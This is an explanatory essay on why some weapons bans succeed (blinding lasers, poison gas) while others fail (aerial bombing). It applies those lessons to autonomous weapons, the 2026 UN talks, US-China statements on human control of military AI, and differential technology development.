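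The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover accidental blinding by a laser rangefinder, or "dazzlers" that blind only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope explains much of its success, since an army can still use a laser to disable an enemy without causing lasting harm. They also find it puzzling that states treat blinding a soldier as worse than killing one. The rule depends more on having a line that everyone can recognise than on that comparison.

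The ban on blinding laser weapons has not been severely tested, because no army has needed to blind its enemies to win a war. There have been minor disputes, though. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied.

The agreement's early date does not fully explain its success, because states also tried to limit bombing early. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, a conference at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign. By then aircraft looked useful, and the states that would later use them as weapons could no longer agree on a ban.

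In the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain. Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 that would have allowed bombing only of military targets, but no government adopted them as a treaty. On the first day of the Second World War, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, but German bombing killed thousands of people in Warsaw that month.

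Britain and Germany limited their bombing of each other until the following spring. The British began bombing German industry in May 1940, just after a German raid destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. In August, German crews dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake, and the British bombed Berlin the next night. Germany began its main assault on London in September.

Poor accuracy made the rule almost impossible to obey. A British study in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who reported hitting their targets had come within five miles of them. The air force could stop bombing at night or accept that its bombs would fall on houses. In February 1942 it made the morale of German workers an official target. Allied bombing eventually killed several hundred thousand German civilians.

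Each side could reach the other's cities, but fear of retaliation did not stop this escalation. People on the ground could not tell a bomb that missed a factory from a deliberate attack on a street, so each government could treat the other's errors as violations and its own reprisals as justified. A laser, by contrast, either was or was not designed to blind people permanently, and one accidental injury does not show which.

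### Poison gas, deterrence and norms

An 1899 declaration at The Hague prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Britain retaliated with chlorine that September. By the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured perhaps a million.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and had no such gap in its wording. But many members reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, so for them the protocol was a promise not to use gas first. In the Second World War the major powers made hundreds of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons but hardly used them on European battlefields.

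Deterrence explains why the rule against using gas failed in the First World War and held in the Second. Suppose gas gives its first user an advantage of 3 units a month until the enemy can reply, and each side loses 1 unit a month once both use it. In 1915 the British took five months to reply, which would give Germany 15 units. Germany would therefore gain overall if the war ended within another 15 months. By 1940 an enemy with filled shells and trained crews could reply within days. A three-day advantage would give the first user 0.3 units, which nine days of mutual use would cancel out.

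Moral objections do not explain why the German army kept gas off the battlefield, because the Nazi government murdered millions of people in gas chambers during the same years. Its victims in the camps could not retaliate, and neither could the Ethiopians whom Italy had gassed. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think that soldiers at war obey limits because they fear reprisals, not international disapproval.

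Discussions inside the British government support the same conclusion. In 1940 Britain planned to spray German troops with mustard gas if they landed on its beaches, despite having joined the Geneva Protocol. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because they expected Germany to retaliate against British cities.

Deterrence worked even where it rested on a mistake. Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agents, far deadlier than any Allied chemical weapon, but did not use them because its experts suspected that the Allies had them too. In Fearon's account, private information usually makes war more likely, but here it prevented an attack.

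The calculation leaves two episodes unexplained. A country about to lose has little time left to suffer retaliation, so Germany should have been most tempted to use its gas stocks in early 1945, yet it did not. Its generals may have feared worse attacks on its cities or punishment after the war. The United States also did not use gas against Japan, although some planners wanted to and by 1945 Japan could do almost nothing to American cities. Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first. That promise and public feeling probably explain American restraint better than fear does.

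The United States refrained from using gas but still caused mass suffering with other weapons. In March 1945, American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. A rule against gas is easy to understand and obey, and a commander who breaks it knows he has done so. Both sides could recognise the rule, and fear of reprisal gave most countries a reason to follow it.

### Applying the factors to AI

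Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology has many civilian uses, but that limits on particular military uses might work. Limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once a person has switched them on, have very different prospects from limits on AI systems that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves.

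| Factor | Autonomous weapons | AI control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, because they work when the enemy jams radio links | Low for a state that expects its forces and leaders to survive an attack |
| Horror | Many people dislike the idea, but the wounds are ordinary | Very great |
| Clarity | Poor, since "human control" has many meanings | Good, since a person must give the order |
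| Checking | Very hard, because the difference may be only software | Hard, because command systems are secret |
| States that must agree | Many, and armed groups can also buy the parts | Nine |

On these factors, autonomous weapons look more like city bombing than like blinding lasers. Armies want them, and a drone that a pilot steers to its target can have the same hardware as one that selects its own. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, with automatic missile defences still allowed, would be clearer but hard to check.

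Maas suggests other reasons for pessimism about AI as a whole. States have found it easier to abandon a technology when developing it was a long, uncertain process with nothing profitable along the way, or when a single institution controlled the work. These conditions fit molecular manufacturing fairly well, but AI companies can sell each improvement as soon as they make it, and several of them compete.

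*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading as a discouraging precedent. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but other countries got the machines anyway. Because the precedent concerns a whole production technology, it counts much more against slowing AI in general than against a rule about one kind of weapon. Similarly, Anthropic lost Pentagon business by refusing to allow autonomous killing, but this did not keep AI out of the armed forces.

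If governments wait until they understand the danger, a general limit could become even harder to reach, because too many of them may have to agree. Most advanced AI chips are in American data centres, but *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the shock of a new technology can make ambitious controls politically possible for a short time, though most such plans fail. In 1946, during the brief period of openness after the war, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. Researchers conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The same would apply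 to an AI agreement that froze the American advantage in chips.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention, whose protocols ban blinding lasers and also cover mines and incendiary weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so any attack must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Governments disagree over whether they need new rules specific to these weapons and whether those rules should be binding.

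In 2023, states asked a group of experts to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2025). The group agreed on elements in 2026 but not on their legal status. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked states to use this text to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.

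In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In November North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system.

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, gave the experts two more years to continue their talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. But decisions require consensus among the 128 members, so any one of them can block an agreement. Around 100 states wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters'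 *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Some delegations at UN talks on autonomous weapons refused to accept "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The group may now write the instrument itself rather than its elements, which is a small change since 2023, but it still has no instruction to write a treaty.

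Campaigners want states to consider leaving the consensus forum, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Those treaties changed the policies of many governments, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers did not join would have the same problem, though it might still make some buyers hesitate and some companies refuse orders.

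The Red Cross proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. This is more likely to work than a general ban on autonomy because armies could keep much of what they value, which is also why the laser protocol worked.

### What the United States and China said

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering any "major military operation" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

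The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The foreign ministry's summary named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the military agreement in no written statement from either side. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

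TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check. The loosest reading of the agreement would prohibit almost nothing. An officer who approves a list of several hundred targets is involved in the decision, and so is a general who orders an attack and leaves each shot to a drone. Frudd also reports that seven weeks before the meeting, Defence Secretary Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

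Presidents Biden and Xi had already reached a more precise understanding on one point in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment, which also has no way to verify compliance. But its line is clear, it involves few participants, and neither country gives up anything it wants by complying. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons, which makes it harder to interpret.

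### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Treaties try to stop harmful uses of a technology. Another approach is to develop protection first. Nick Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, calling it differential technological development. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems to exist before many independent powers had the means to attack.

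Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, *Differential technology development*. They distinguish several ways one technology can reduce the risks of another. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology less likely to cause harm, as better containment does for a laboratory. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from it. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger.

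The approach is directly relevant to the early phase of a new weapon. Suppose a weapon will become available in ten years and an adequate defence in fourteen, with a 3 per cent chance of a devastating attack in each unprotected year. The risk over the four-year gap is about 11.5 per cent. If extra funding brings the defence forward by two years and controls delay the weapon by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 3 per cent, without anyone having to give up the weapon permanently.

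The most common objection is that protective and harmful tools often rely on the same knowledge and technology. Researchers need to understand a virus to make a vaccine, and software that finds flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix those flaws. In the example, if research brought both the weapon and the defence forward by two years, the gap would start two years sooner but still last four years. If it brought the weapon forward by two years and the defence by one, the gap would grow to five years and the risk would rise to about 14 per cent.

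Defensive and offensive tools overlap to varying degrees, so governments can choose defenses that are harder to turn into weapons. Better ventilation and masks protect people against an engineered virus without teaching anyone how to make one. Sandbrink and the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz also distinguish between types of vaccine. Some use a modified virus to carry their ingredients into the body, and research on helping that virus evade immunity could also help someone design a weapon. RNA vaccines avoid most of this problem. Even when defenders and attackers would use the same tool, defenders can get access first, as when Anthropic offered them Mythos. This helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model.

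People still have to predict whom a line of research will help, often years ahead. Bacteriology led to both vaccines and anthrax weapons, and few people in 1876 could have estimated how its benefits would compare with its harms. Such effects are easier to predict for equipment with one function, such as an air filter, than for a general-purpose technology like AI.

Much of this approach does not need consensus, as the Geneva talks do. One country can pay for air filters, vaccines or safer software even if its rivals refuse to cooperate, and the results may also protect other countries. Slowing the dangerous technology is harder, because a country that slows down alone may only lose its lead.

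Protection can also increase danger when only one side has it. A state with an effective missile shield might feel safe enough to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, might strike before the shield was ready. That was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Air filters and vaccines carry much less of this risk, particularly if other countries can have them too.
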